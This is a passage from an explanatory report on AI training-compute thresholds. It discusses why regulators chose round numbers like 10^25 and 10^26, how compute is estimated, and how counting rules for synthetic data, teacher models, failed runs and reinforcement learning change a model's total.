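Which numbers count as round also depends on the number system. Danish is closely related to Norwegian but builds many of its larger number words on twenties. Sixty is "three twenties", and fifty is literally "half-third times twenty". In 2005 Krifka counted web pages containing number words in both languages. In Norwegian, the word for fifty appeared on 81,200 pages, twice as many as forty and four times as many as sixty. In Danish, fifty appeared on only 15,500 pages, fewer than forty (26,800) or sixty (36,400). Danes presumably have as much reason as Norwegians to mention fifty of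 something, but their word for it is more awkward.

Which numbers are round depends on the base used for counting. In base two, which makers of computer memory use, the closest round number to the EU's threshold of 10^25 is 2^83, or about 9.7 × 10^24, which is 3 per cent lower. In 2023, a threshold of 2^83 would have divided the leading models in the same way, except that Inflection-2, listed at 1.0 × 10^25, would have been slightly above the threshold instead of on it. The closest power of two to 10^26 is 2^86, or 7.7 × 10^25. In base 20, 20^20 is close to 10^26, at 1.05 × 10^26, but no power of 20 is close to 10^25. The nearest is 20^19, or 5.2 × 10^24, which is low enough to have covered PaLM 2 as well.

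The number base also determines how far apart candidate thresholds are. Powers of ten are a factor of ten apart, though nothing about AI models makes that the right step. Powers of two are a factor of two apart, so three of them fall between 10^25 and 10^26, and people who used them would probably regard a factor of two as the natural size for a revision.

### What a round number tells the reader

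Near Zurich airport, a road sign warns drivers of a stop sign 103 metres ahead. Krifka says that visitors find it ridiculously precise, though nobody would notice a sign for 100 metres. He explains that a speaker who means "around forty" would say "forty" because it is shorter than "thirty-eight" or "forty-one", so a listener can infer that a speaker who says "thirty-eight" means exactly that. "Forty" could be exact or approximate. The approximate reading covers several values and the exact reading covers one, so without other clues the listener should assume that the speaker is approximating.

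By the same reasoning, a threshold of 1.7 × 10^25 would imply that its drafters had some reason to reject 1.6 and 1.8. If they had none, readers would think the drafters knew more than they did. A power of ten doesn't imply that precision, so a drafter with only a rough idea of the right number can honestly use one. The Commission and MIRI both presented their figures as provisional, which fits this explanation.

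Research on prices suggests that people defer more to precise figures. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* compares items that online sellers listed at multiples of $100 with items listed at nearby precise prices. The round listings drew offers 5 to 8 per cent lower, but the offers came 6 to 11 days sooner, and the items were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to sell. The paper attributes this to impatient sellers using round prices to show that they will accept less. Buyers may also offer more at a precise price because they think the seller knows the item's value. A threshold of 1.7 × 10^25 would probably look better researched than 10^25 and be harder to argue with, even if no more research had gone into it.

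These sales are compatible with Schelling's view that round numbers end haggling, even though round asking prices invited it. An asking price opens a negotiation, whereas his round numbers, like the house prices, are where negotiations end. The EU's history fits both patterns. The 10^26 in the Council's draft of November 2023 lasted ten days, and the 10^25 that replaced it has lasted three years. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and the two figures are equally round.

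Recent experiments also cast doubt on Krifka's account of what listeners do. In *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, Katzir and Ariel (2026) told 420 Americans that a speaker had said, for example, that a bowl held 30 marbles, and then told them that it held 33. The participants were more willing to call the statement a reasonable description if its number was round than if it was one like 32, so they evidently knew that people round.

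Katzir and Ariel then asked 236 other people what the speaker had meant. When the speaker had said "about 30" or "about 32", participants agreed 86 per cent of the time that this meant a range of three either side. Without the "about", they agreed only 10 per cent of the time, and hardly more often for round numbers than for others. Some participants might have had a different range in mind, so the researchers ran the test again with "close to 30" in place of the range. Participants then agreed 37 per cent of the time for numbers without "about", with no reliable difference between round and other numbers. People take round numbers as exact by default, even though they know that speakers use them loosely.

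The experiments used marbles and books in quantities below a hundred, so readers may treat 10^25 differently. If they don't, a drafter can write 10^25 to mean "about this size" while most readers, not only lawyers, read it as exact.

### Round numbers as targets

Psychologists have found that people work harder to reach a round number even when it brings no reward. *Round Numbers as Goals* (Devin Pope and Uri Simonsohn, 2011) examined three decades of baseball statistics and, according to Scientific American, more than four million scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Players were four times as likely to finish a season with a batting average of .300 as with .299, because some changed how they played or let a substitute bat for them as the season ended. Students who scored just below a round number, such as 1290, were more likely to retake the exam than those who scored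 just above it. The extra points seem to have made no difference to admissions, since Simonsohn found that universities accepted students with 1390 as often as students with 1400, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Students Are More Likely to Retake the SAT if Their Score Ends*.

If AI developers behave like these students, some will train a model slightly longer to announce that it passed 10^26. A legal threshold gives them the opposite incentive, to stop just short of it. Training runs would therefore cluster just above a power of ten unless it is a legal threshold, in which case they would cluster just below. Pope and Simonsohn had exact scores, but outside estimates of training compute are often too uncertain to show whether a run stopped just above or just below a power of ten, so nobody can yet check this.

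Reference points may influence legislators more than developers. If people think of models above 10^26 as a new class, a law that starts there will seem natural to them. This is speculation, and the reasoning would apply equally to 10^25 or 10^27.

### Copying

Copying explains why five American texts all use 10^26, which the explanations so far do not. Schelling observed that precedent has an influence on bargaining "that greatly exceeds its logical importance or legal force". One strike settlement often becomes the pattern for later ones, and several Middle Eastern oil agreements adopted an equal split of royalties within a few years of the Second World War. A legislator who reuses an existing threshold can easily explain where the number came from, and companies have one figure to watch instead of two.

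Copying explains why the executive order and the state laws all use 10^26, but not why the number is round. If *Frontier AI Regulation* had given 6 × 10^25 as its example in July 2023, the order and the laws might all use 6 × 10^25 today.

### Comparing the explanations with the record

At least three times, drafters have changed a threshold for new models, or advisers have proposed changing one, by exactly a factor of ten. The EU's negotiators went from 10^26 to 10^25, the Commission went from 10^22 to 10^23 for general-purpose models, and Erben and colleagues propose raising 10^25 to 10^26. The training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a regulator who simply followed that growth would sometimes have multiplied the threshold by five or twenty. Schelling's account predicts changes by whole factors of ten, but scientific notation and the habit of rounding numbers known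 only roughly would also produce them.

Rules written by a single body help to separate these explanations. A focal point helps people to agree, but the White House didn't have to agree on a number with anyone outside the government when it wrote the executive order. The small teams behind the treaty proposals didn't need outside agreement either. They may have been anticipating real negotiations, as MIRI's team was, but drafters chose powers of ten whether or not they expected to bargain. If the need to agree were the main cause, the proposals should also have converged on one figure, but their bans start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

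Scientific notation can't be the whole explanation either. The Council's draft used 10,000 business users as a test of a model's reach, and SB 1047 used a cost of $100 million, both powers of ten written in ordinary digits. The American export rules also use ordinary digits, but their thresholds are 4,800 for chips and 790 million for national imports. The second figure began as a round number of chips, 50,000 H100s, and stopped looking round when officials converted it to another unit. Forty-five minutes is similarly round when counted in quarter-hours but not in tens.

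The limit of 4,800 is the most informative case. Officials chose it over the rounder 5,000 because they wanted to restrict the A100, which scores 4,992. This fits the idea that drafters use round numbers when they know only roughly where a limit should be, and more exact ones when they must separate one known product from another. No government has yet had to give up a power of ten for this reason when setting a training compute threshold, because one happened to fall in the gap the EU needed in 2023.

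The most plausible explanation is that rough knowledge and scientific notation make the figures round, and that copying makes the American ones identical. Focal points and the effort of passing a delegated act may both help to explain why the EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 after the reason for it lapsed. The next revision of that threshold could provide some evidence. A rise to 10^26 would fit every explanation except copying the current figure. A rise to 5 × 10^25 would suggest that legislators can agree on an intermediate number and keep to it, which would count against both Schelling's account and the idea that drafters consider only the exponent.

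## How is training compute measured, and how far apart are two careful estimates?

Developers and outsiders have to calculate training compute from other quantities, because computing clusters have no meter that adds up the operations that go into a model. Estimation error is the gap between the calculated number and the true one. It remains even when everyone agrees on what to count, for example that the total excludes discarded experiments.

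Software tools called profilers are meant to count operations while a program runs, but Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, advises caution because the profilers its researchers tried ignored some operations and miscounted others. Some profilers also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because chips carry out the pair in a single step, while chip makers count it as two. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, this difference in counting is the most common source of factor-of-two discrepancies between papers.

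Most estimates therefore come from one of two formulas, which both follow the chip makers' convention. The architecture method uses the model's size and the amount of training data. The hardware method uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

### The architecture method

The European Commission used six operations per parameter per token to calculate its threshold for general-purpose models. Two of the six come from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. For each token, the chips multiply each parameter by a number that depends on the text and add the result to a running sum.

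The other four operations come from the backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model consists of layers, each feeding the next. For each layer, the chips calculate how the prediction error depends on the layer's parameters. They also calculate how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that they can repeat the process for the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or two operations per parameter.

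The adjustment also takes some arithmetic, but developers make it only once for each large batch of tokens, so it adds very little to the total. The formula is therefore C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published unusually full details of its training. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper.

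Because the formula is a product, a percentage error in either input causes the same percentage error in the result. An outsider who thought Meta had used 20 trillion tokens would get an answer 28 per cent too high.

The factor of six is an approximation, and it works worst for small models. A layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's documentation gives 7.0 × 10^18 operations for the Transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow. The simple formula, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 37 per cent more. About 62 million of those parameters are in tables where the model looks up words, which takes no arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 405B, such a table holds only about half a per cent of the parameters.

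The simple formula also leaves out part of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. Nvidia publishes a more detailed formula for Llama 3.1 405B in its instructions for testing chips. It gives 2.65 trillion operations per token, against 2.43 trillion from the simple formula, and nearly all of the difference comes from the comparisons between tokens. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, Nvidia's figure amounts to 4.1 × 10^25 operations, 9 per cent more than the simple formula gives.

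Nvidia's calculation assumes texts of 8,192 tokens, but longer texts require more comparisons per token. For a text of 131,072 tokens, Nvidia's formula gives more arithmetic for the comparisons than for the rest of the model combined. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that about 5 per cent of Llama's training involved texts of roughly that length. Their own detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25, and the simple formula gives a figure about 6 per cent lower. They consider this close enough to recommend the simple formula in most cases.

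Their total is slightly lower than the one from Nvidia's formula, even though it allows for the long texts. Two details seem to explain this. Nvidia's formula counts comparisons between all tokens, but a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which halves the number. Nvidia's worked example also uses 16 key-value heads, which are part of the attention step, while Meta's paper gives 8. With 8 heads, half the comparisons and 5 per cent long texts, Nvidia's formula also gives 4.06 × 10^25.

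A much larger mistake is possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent models. Only these active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so N should be 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

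The ratio is even larger for some other models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates the compute of Trinity Large at 1.3 × 10^24, using its 13 billion active parameters. The model has 400 billion parameters in total, so mistakenly using that number would multiply the estimate by 31. Developers know how many parameters are active, but an outsider can't tell from the total alone.

### The hardware method

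The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI's example is Image GPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30 per cent utilisation, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

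OpenAI supplied the chip time and the type of chip, but Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation and the number format. If the utilisation was 50 per cent, the estimate should be two thirds higher, at 1.35 × 10^22.

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent. Published figures range from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

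Utilisation can differ quite a lot even for the same model on the same kind of chip. Meta achieved 38 to 43 per cent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Nvidia achieved 54 to 55 per cent when it tested the model on 576 to 2,304 H100s with the same number format. Outsiders rarely have such figures. When Epoch AI analysed what was driving the growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its sample.

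Not knowing the utilisation adds only a limited error to the estimate. If the true value lies between 30 and 50 per cent, a guess of 39 per cent is wrong by at most a factor of 1.3. For a range of 20 to 60 per cent, a guess of 35 per cent is wrong by at most a factor of 1.75.

The number format can cause a larger error. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and an H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers but 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported a week of training on one V100 chip. They did not report the number format or whether they had used the chip's fast circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

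When the number format is missing, Epoch AI's researchers guess it from the date and the developer. Before 2019, most people used 32-bit numbers. Companies training large models later had a strong reason to switch to faster formats, but academics often kept their software's default setting. The 2022 guide's researchers asked a few PhD students about this, and the typical answer was along the lines of "I press the train button and wait".

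Knowing the number format doesn't remove the error if utilisation is still a guess, because utilisation depends on the format. In Nvidia's tests on 576 chips, switching Llama 3.1 405B from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled the chips' peak speed but made training only 1.6 times faster, so utilisation fell from 55 per cent to 44.

DeepSeek-V3 is a more extreme case. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800 and used 8-bit numbers. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, an outsider who assumed 40 per cent utilisation would calculate 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is 2.4 times the architecture method's 3.3 × 10^24. For the two estimates to agree, utilisation would have to be only 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, or 33 per cent of the 16-bit peak, so the outsider would have come closer by assuming 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek may have done enough of the work in longer formats that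 the 8-bit peak was not a realistic reference.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* checked DeepSeek's figures in the other direction, estimating chip time from the model's design. Its formulas give 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10 per cent below the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

### How closely the methods agree

Meta published enough to apply both methods to Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page includes Meta's figure of 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model, and Meta's technical paper reports about 400 trillion operations per second per chip for the main configuration. Multiplying the chip time by the speed gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

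| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, 6 × N × D | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia's formula, with texts of 8,192 tokens | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at the speed Meta measured | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at a guessed utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent | 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 |

With Meta's own inputs, the highest estimate is 17 per cent above the lowest. The hardware estimate may be higher because the chip-hours include some time when the chips weren't doing the main training. Hardware failures probably account for little of that time, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures, which came every three hours, reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent. Later stages of training may account for more, since Meta describes its chip-hour figure as the total time required to train the model.

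The two methods are not fully independent, because developers usually calculate utilisation from an estimate of operations per token. They multiply that estimate, which comes from an architecture formula, by the number of tokens processed per second, then divide by the chips' peak speed. Anyone who puts that utilisation into the hardware method is therefore using the same estimate of operations per token again. Agreement between the methods shows that the developer's chip-hours and token count are consistent, but not whether six operations per parameter was the right number to use.

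Epoch AI's 2022 guide compared the estimation methods on a few models and found that their results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. A footnote rounds this up, saying that the estimates "tend to be within a factor of 2 of each other". Erben and colleagues cite the guide as showing that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs.

Their own comparison, which uses Epoch AI's data, doesn't support a maximum difference of a factor of two. It covers 23 models whose developers had disclosed everything both methods need. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If each ratio is the higher estimate divided by the lower, as their calculations imply, at least one pair must have differed by a factor of about 2.5 to produce a spread that wide. The estimates correlated strongly, with an R²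 of 0.897, but this is weak evidence of precision because estimates in a sample that spans many orders of magnitude can correlate closely even if most pairs differ by a factor of two.

Oddly, models with full disclosure show larger gaps between estimates than models with guessed inputs. The small size of the 2022 sample may be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that published chip-hours often cover more or less than the run that produced the model, even when the inputs look complete. Part of the gap would then come from differences in what people counted.

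Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean. For a typical pair, this mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, the mean of 3.8 and 4.4 × 10^25 is 4.1 × 10^25, close to the detailed counts. Averaging helps when the two estimates err in opposite directions, but not when both leave out the same operations. They also stress that neither method gives the exact number of operations, which can change with details such as the chip's driver software and how the program is compiled.

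### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three grades. Each grade stands for a 90 per cent interval, a range that should contain the model's true training compute nine times out of ten.

| Grade | 90 per cent interval | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | From a third of the estimate to 3 times the estimate | The developer reported the figures, or only the utilisation is missing |
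| Likely | From a tenth to 10 times | Further details are missing, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | From 1/31 to 31 times | The main inputs are themselves estimates, as with GPT-4 |

The intervals extend half an order of magnitude, one order, or one and a half orders on either side of the estimate. The top of a Speculative interval is therefore about a thousand times the bottom.

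These categories are broad, and the error for a particular model may be much smaller. Epoch AI grades a model Confident when the developer has published its compute, parameters and data, and says that in such cases "there is little room for error". It gives the same grade to a model whose utilisation it had to guess. A threefold error around Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 would allow a range from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, while the estimates from Meta's own inputs all lie between 3.8 and 4.4 × 10^25. The grade is also set by whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain, so a model with a good compute figure can get a poor grade if the size of its dataset is unknown.

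OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so Epoch AI relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) puts it at up to 3 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's later figure is about 2 × 10^25. A factor of 31 either way from the later figure gives a range of 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, so based on the grade alone, GPT-4 could be well below the EU's threshold or well above the American one.

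When even second-hand reports are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. Its researchers take other models with known compute and, for each of many tests, fit a curve relating compute to score. They then use the curves to estimate how much compute the model would have needed to reach its scores. They prefer to compare models with similarly efficient training methods, because a more efficient developer gets the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave these estimates out of studies of how well compute predicts ability, because the estimates already assume that it does.

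### What a developer can know

Most of the large errors come from missing information that the developer has. An outsider may not know how many parameters are active, how many tokens the developer used or what number format the chips ran in. The developer knows all three because it chose them, and it can calculate utilisation from the batch times its training software records instead of guessing.

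With those inputs, a developer can replace the simple formula with a count of each layer, as Nvidia did for Llama. The remaining differences are a few per cent, far below the 30 per cent error that the Commission's guidelines tolerate, and come mostly from conventions, such as whether to count comparisons that the model doesn't use. Erben and colleagues expect major developers to track their compute carefully anyway because it is so expensive, but add that internal records may be less formal than a regulator would want.

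Few developers share their training compute figures. *Please Report Your Compute* looked at the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 and found that none stated its training compute unambiguously.

Experts disagree about which method a developer should use. Epoch AI prefers the architecture method whenever there is enough information, because it doesn't depend on utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, though one of them, Jaime Sevilla, also co-wrote *Please Report Your Compute*, which calls the architecture method generally more accurate. They recommend the hardware method mainly because it works the same way for any training technique and keeps the model's design and data private. Its main weakness, the need to guess utilisation, largely disappears when the developer does the calculation. But the hardware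 method can't easily separate different activities on the same chips, so it suits a rule that counts everything better than one with many exceptions.

A developer using the architecture method can forecast training compute from only the planned number of parameters and tokens. The hardware method also requires a forecast of utilisation, which developers can base on small test runs.

### What an inspector could measure

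A government that doesn't trust a developer's figures could try to measure the computation from outside. A 2026 experiment tested this on a machine with two Nvidia V100 chips. The experimenter ran 88 small programs that imitated language model training, and calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices the chips multiplied. A separate program estimated the total without access to the code, using the chips' power consumption, their memory activity and the traffic between them.

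The experimenter calibrated the estimating program on two thirds of the workloads to relate these signals to the number of operations, then tested it on the rest. This was repeated with 200 random splits. Half of the estimates for the held-out workloads were within 15.1 per cent of the true value. This median error fell to 12.9 per cent when the program used power alone, and to 10.4 per cent when a small neural network using several signals replaced the simple equation. Deliberate attempts to conceal computation raised the error.

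Measuring an honest workload on this machine from outside was therefore easier than estimating the training compute of many commercial models from public information. But the test favoured the program, which had learned from similar workloads on the same two chips. Nobody has shown the same accuracy on a cluster with tens of thousands of chips. Half of the errors were also larger than the median of 10.4 per cent.

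Research on newer chips suggests that power consumption remains a useful signal of training compute. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (2025) predicted the power consumption of H100 servers from the number of operations, with an average error of 11.5 per cent. The common shortcut of assuming that chips always draw their maximum rated power gave errors of 27 to 37 per cent. An inspector would have to estimate operations from power instead, and the error might then be different.

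Power readings show how much work the chips did, but not which model the work contributed to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to record this. Whenever a chip produced an intermediate result, its secure processor would attach a receipt showing how many operations had gone into that result, and the next processor would add its own receipt. An inspector could follow the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting values and add up the operations. The processors would need to track the origin of each result in some detail, because the same computation can feed into several later results and the inspector might otherwise count it twice.

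## How much does the total depend on what is counted?

Two people with the same perfect records of a model's development can reach very different totals for its training compute if they use different counting rules. Suppose the developer abandoned one attempt, then trained the model partly on text that another model wrote. The records might show exactly how many operations went into the abandoned attempt and the text, but whether those operations belong in the model's training compute depends on the counting rule.

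### One model, four totals

Imagine a company that knows exactly how much compute it spent on each part of a project.

| Part of the project | Operations |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a huge body of text | 7 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores | 2 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data: writing training text with another model and keeping it private | 1.75 × 10^24 |
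| Failed runs | 3 × 10^24 |
| Training a larger "teacher" model for the new model to imitate | 2 × 10^25 |

To keep the example simple, assume the company used the teacher on so little text that running it cost almost nothing.

The AI industry has its own counting rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), a brief from a consortium of leading developers, leaves out discarded versions of a model and doesn't mention synthetic data or teachers. If this omission means that neither counts, the total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

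Erben and colleagues also arrive at 9 × 10^24. They count computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state, such as its own attempts at a task. They exclude computation used for reusable datasets, training a teacher model and failed runs.

Under recital 111 in the AI Act's preamble, the total covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as synthetic data generation. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not failed experiments or the training of teacher models. By this count, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

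Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, count everything "upstream of the final system", including teacher models and data preparation. They also object to leaving out discarded versions. Their total is about 3.4 × 10^25.

| Does it count? | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
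| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | No stated rule | No, if reusable | Yes, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training a teacher | No stated rule | No | No | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No stated rule | Usually no | No | Yes |
| Failed runs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Merged models | Add them up, if the developer then trains them together | Add them up, with exceptions | Add them up | Add them up |
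| Total for the example | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

Some entries for Casper and colleagues, such as those on reward models and merged models, follow from their general principle. The highest total is 3.75 times the lowest, even though all the measurements are correct. Two totals are below the EU's threshold and two are above it. EU rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), so a company that uses the wrong counting rule now risks a fine.

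The rules can also change quickly. In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office proposed counting teachers in a draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, but warned that the draft did not prejudge the final decision. Casper and colleagues used this draft, so their chart comparing different approaches shows the Commission counting teachers. By July the Commission had decided to leave them out. If nothing else in the counting rules changed, the company's total would have fallen from 3.1 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^25 in three months.

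### Synthetic data

According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training, the same proportion as in the example above. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, but *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* reports that generating data can double a project's total compute expenses.

Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out of the total because a developer can reuse it to train any number of models, just as with text written by people. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which model. However, they acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it.

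The Commission counts the computation behind rejected samples as well as accepted ones. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public material. Taken literally, this exemption would let the company in the example publish its synthetic data and lower its total to 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, without changing the model.

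Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can also make a total harder to measure. Phi-4's synthetic data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. To calculate that compute, a developer would need to know how many parameters GPT-4o uses for each token, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting BERT's training would multiply DistilBERT's total by about 34.

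If teachers weren't counted, a company could put most of its compute into a teacher and release only the student, which might fall below the threshold. Casper and colleagues want counting rules that prevent this kind of gaming. But if teachers were counted in full, every student whose teacher was above 10^25 would be over the threshold too, however small and weak the student was. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert the abilities a model gains from another into an amount of compute. They count the compute used to run the teacher, but not the compute used to train it.

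Running a teacher takes only a forward pass on each token, which uses a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size. A teacher with three times as many parameters as its student therefore uses as much compute per token as training the student does. The Commission exempts training a teacher but doesn't mention running one. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so the compute used to run a teacher probably counts.

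The total also depends on whether it includes the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission does not count the training of reward models. Erben and colleagues usually don't either, but they do count it when the reward model and the model it scores improve each other during training.

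Sometimes the choice of rule makes no practical difference. Erben and colleagues worked through the case of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI trained to prefer the better of two answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, including those needed to run a reference copy of the model. The model's earlier training had taken about 4 × 10^25, roughly 80,000 times as many.

### Reinforcement learning

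All four sets of rules include reinforcement learning, but a careless count can miss much of its compute. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes two operations per parameter per token. The developer then trains it on some or all of those attempts, which takes the usual six. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generating the attempts takes 20 operations for every six used in training. Someone who applied the usual formula only to the tokens used for training would miss more than three quarters of the compute.

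The gap was far wider for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching possible future positions before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training on the move took only about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. They count the search because the resulting positions were useful mainly for training that particular version of the program.

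Which training stages are counted matters more as developers shift compute from pre-training to later stages, called post-training. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. For Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained to reason through problems, took about a fifth as much as pre-training.

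In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute spent on reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would mean reinforcement learning used twice as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to make up most of the training compute in leading models soon. Such rapid growth can't last long, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a developer's training budget, it can grow no faster than the budget. Little public evidence exists on the exact share. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, DeepSeek was the only major developer of reasoning models that had published details of its training methods and compute use.

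Counting all the compute used for reinforcement learning may still understate its effect on what a model can do. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. The additional training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Together with longer reasoning before each answer, it raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. A simple sum gives operations in pre-training and reinforcement learning equal weight, which makes the total easier to check but a worse guide to what the model can do.

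### Failed runs and repeated work

Developers learn from failed runs, so those runs contribute something to the final model. Erben and colleagues compare these runs to earlier published research, which also helps developers but nobody adds to a model's total. The Commission likewise leaves out compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

The amount of compute used outside final training runs could be large, since Denain and Wu found that those runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research and development compute. Much of the rest may benefit several models, so a regulator that wanted to count it would have to divide it among them or count it more than once. A failed run is easier to assign to a model if the developer uses its parameters as the starting point for another run. In that case the Commission's rules include the failed run's compute, because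 they count the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

Recomputation is less controversial. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would add two operations to the usual six, or a third more compute. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission leave these operations out because recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable.

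A developer who estimates compute from chip use has to subtract recomputed operations. In the example, full recomputation would raise the apparent pre-training compute from 7 × 10^24 to 9.3 × 10^24. Adding reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.13 × 10^25, under rules that should give 9 × 10^24.

### Merged models

Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model, should count as 10^26. They argue that combining models mostly uses existing abilities and doesn't necessarily create new ones, so they recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25.

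The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the parameters that go into a model, which gives 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum does the same if the developer trains the combined model further to integrate its parts. The choice of rule changes the total by a factor of ten, which is also the difference between the EU and American thresholds.

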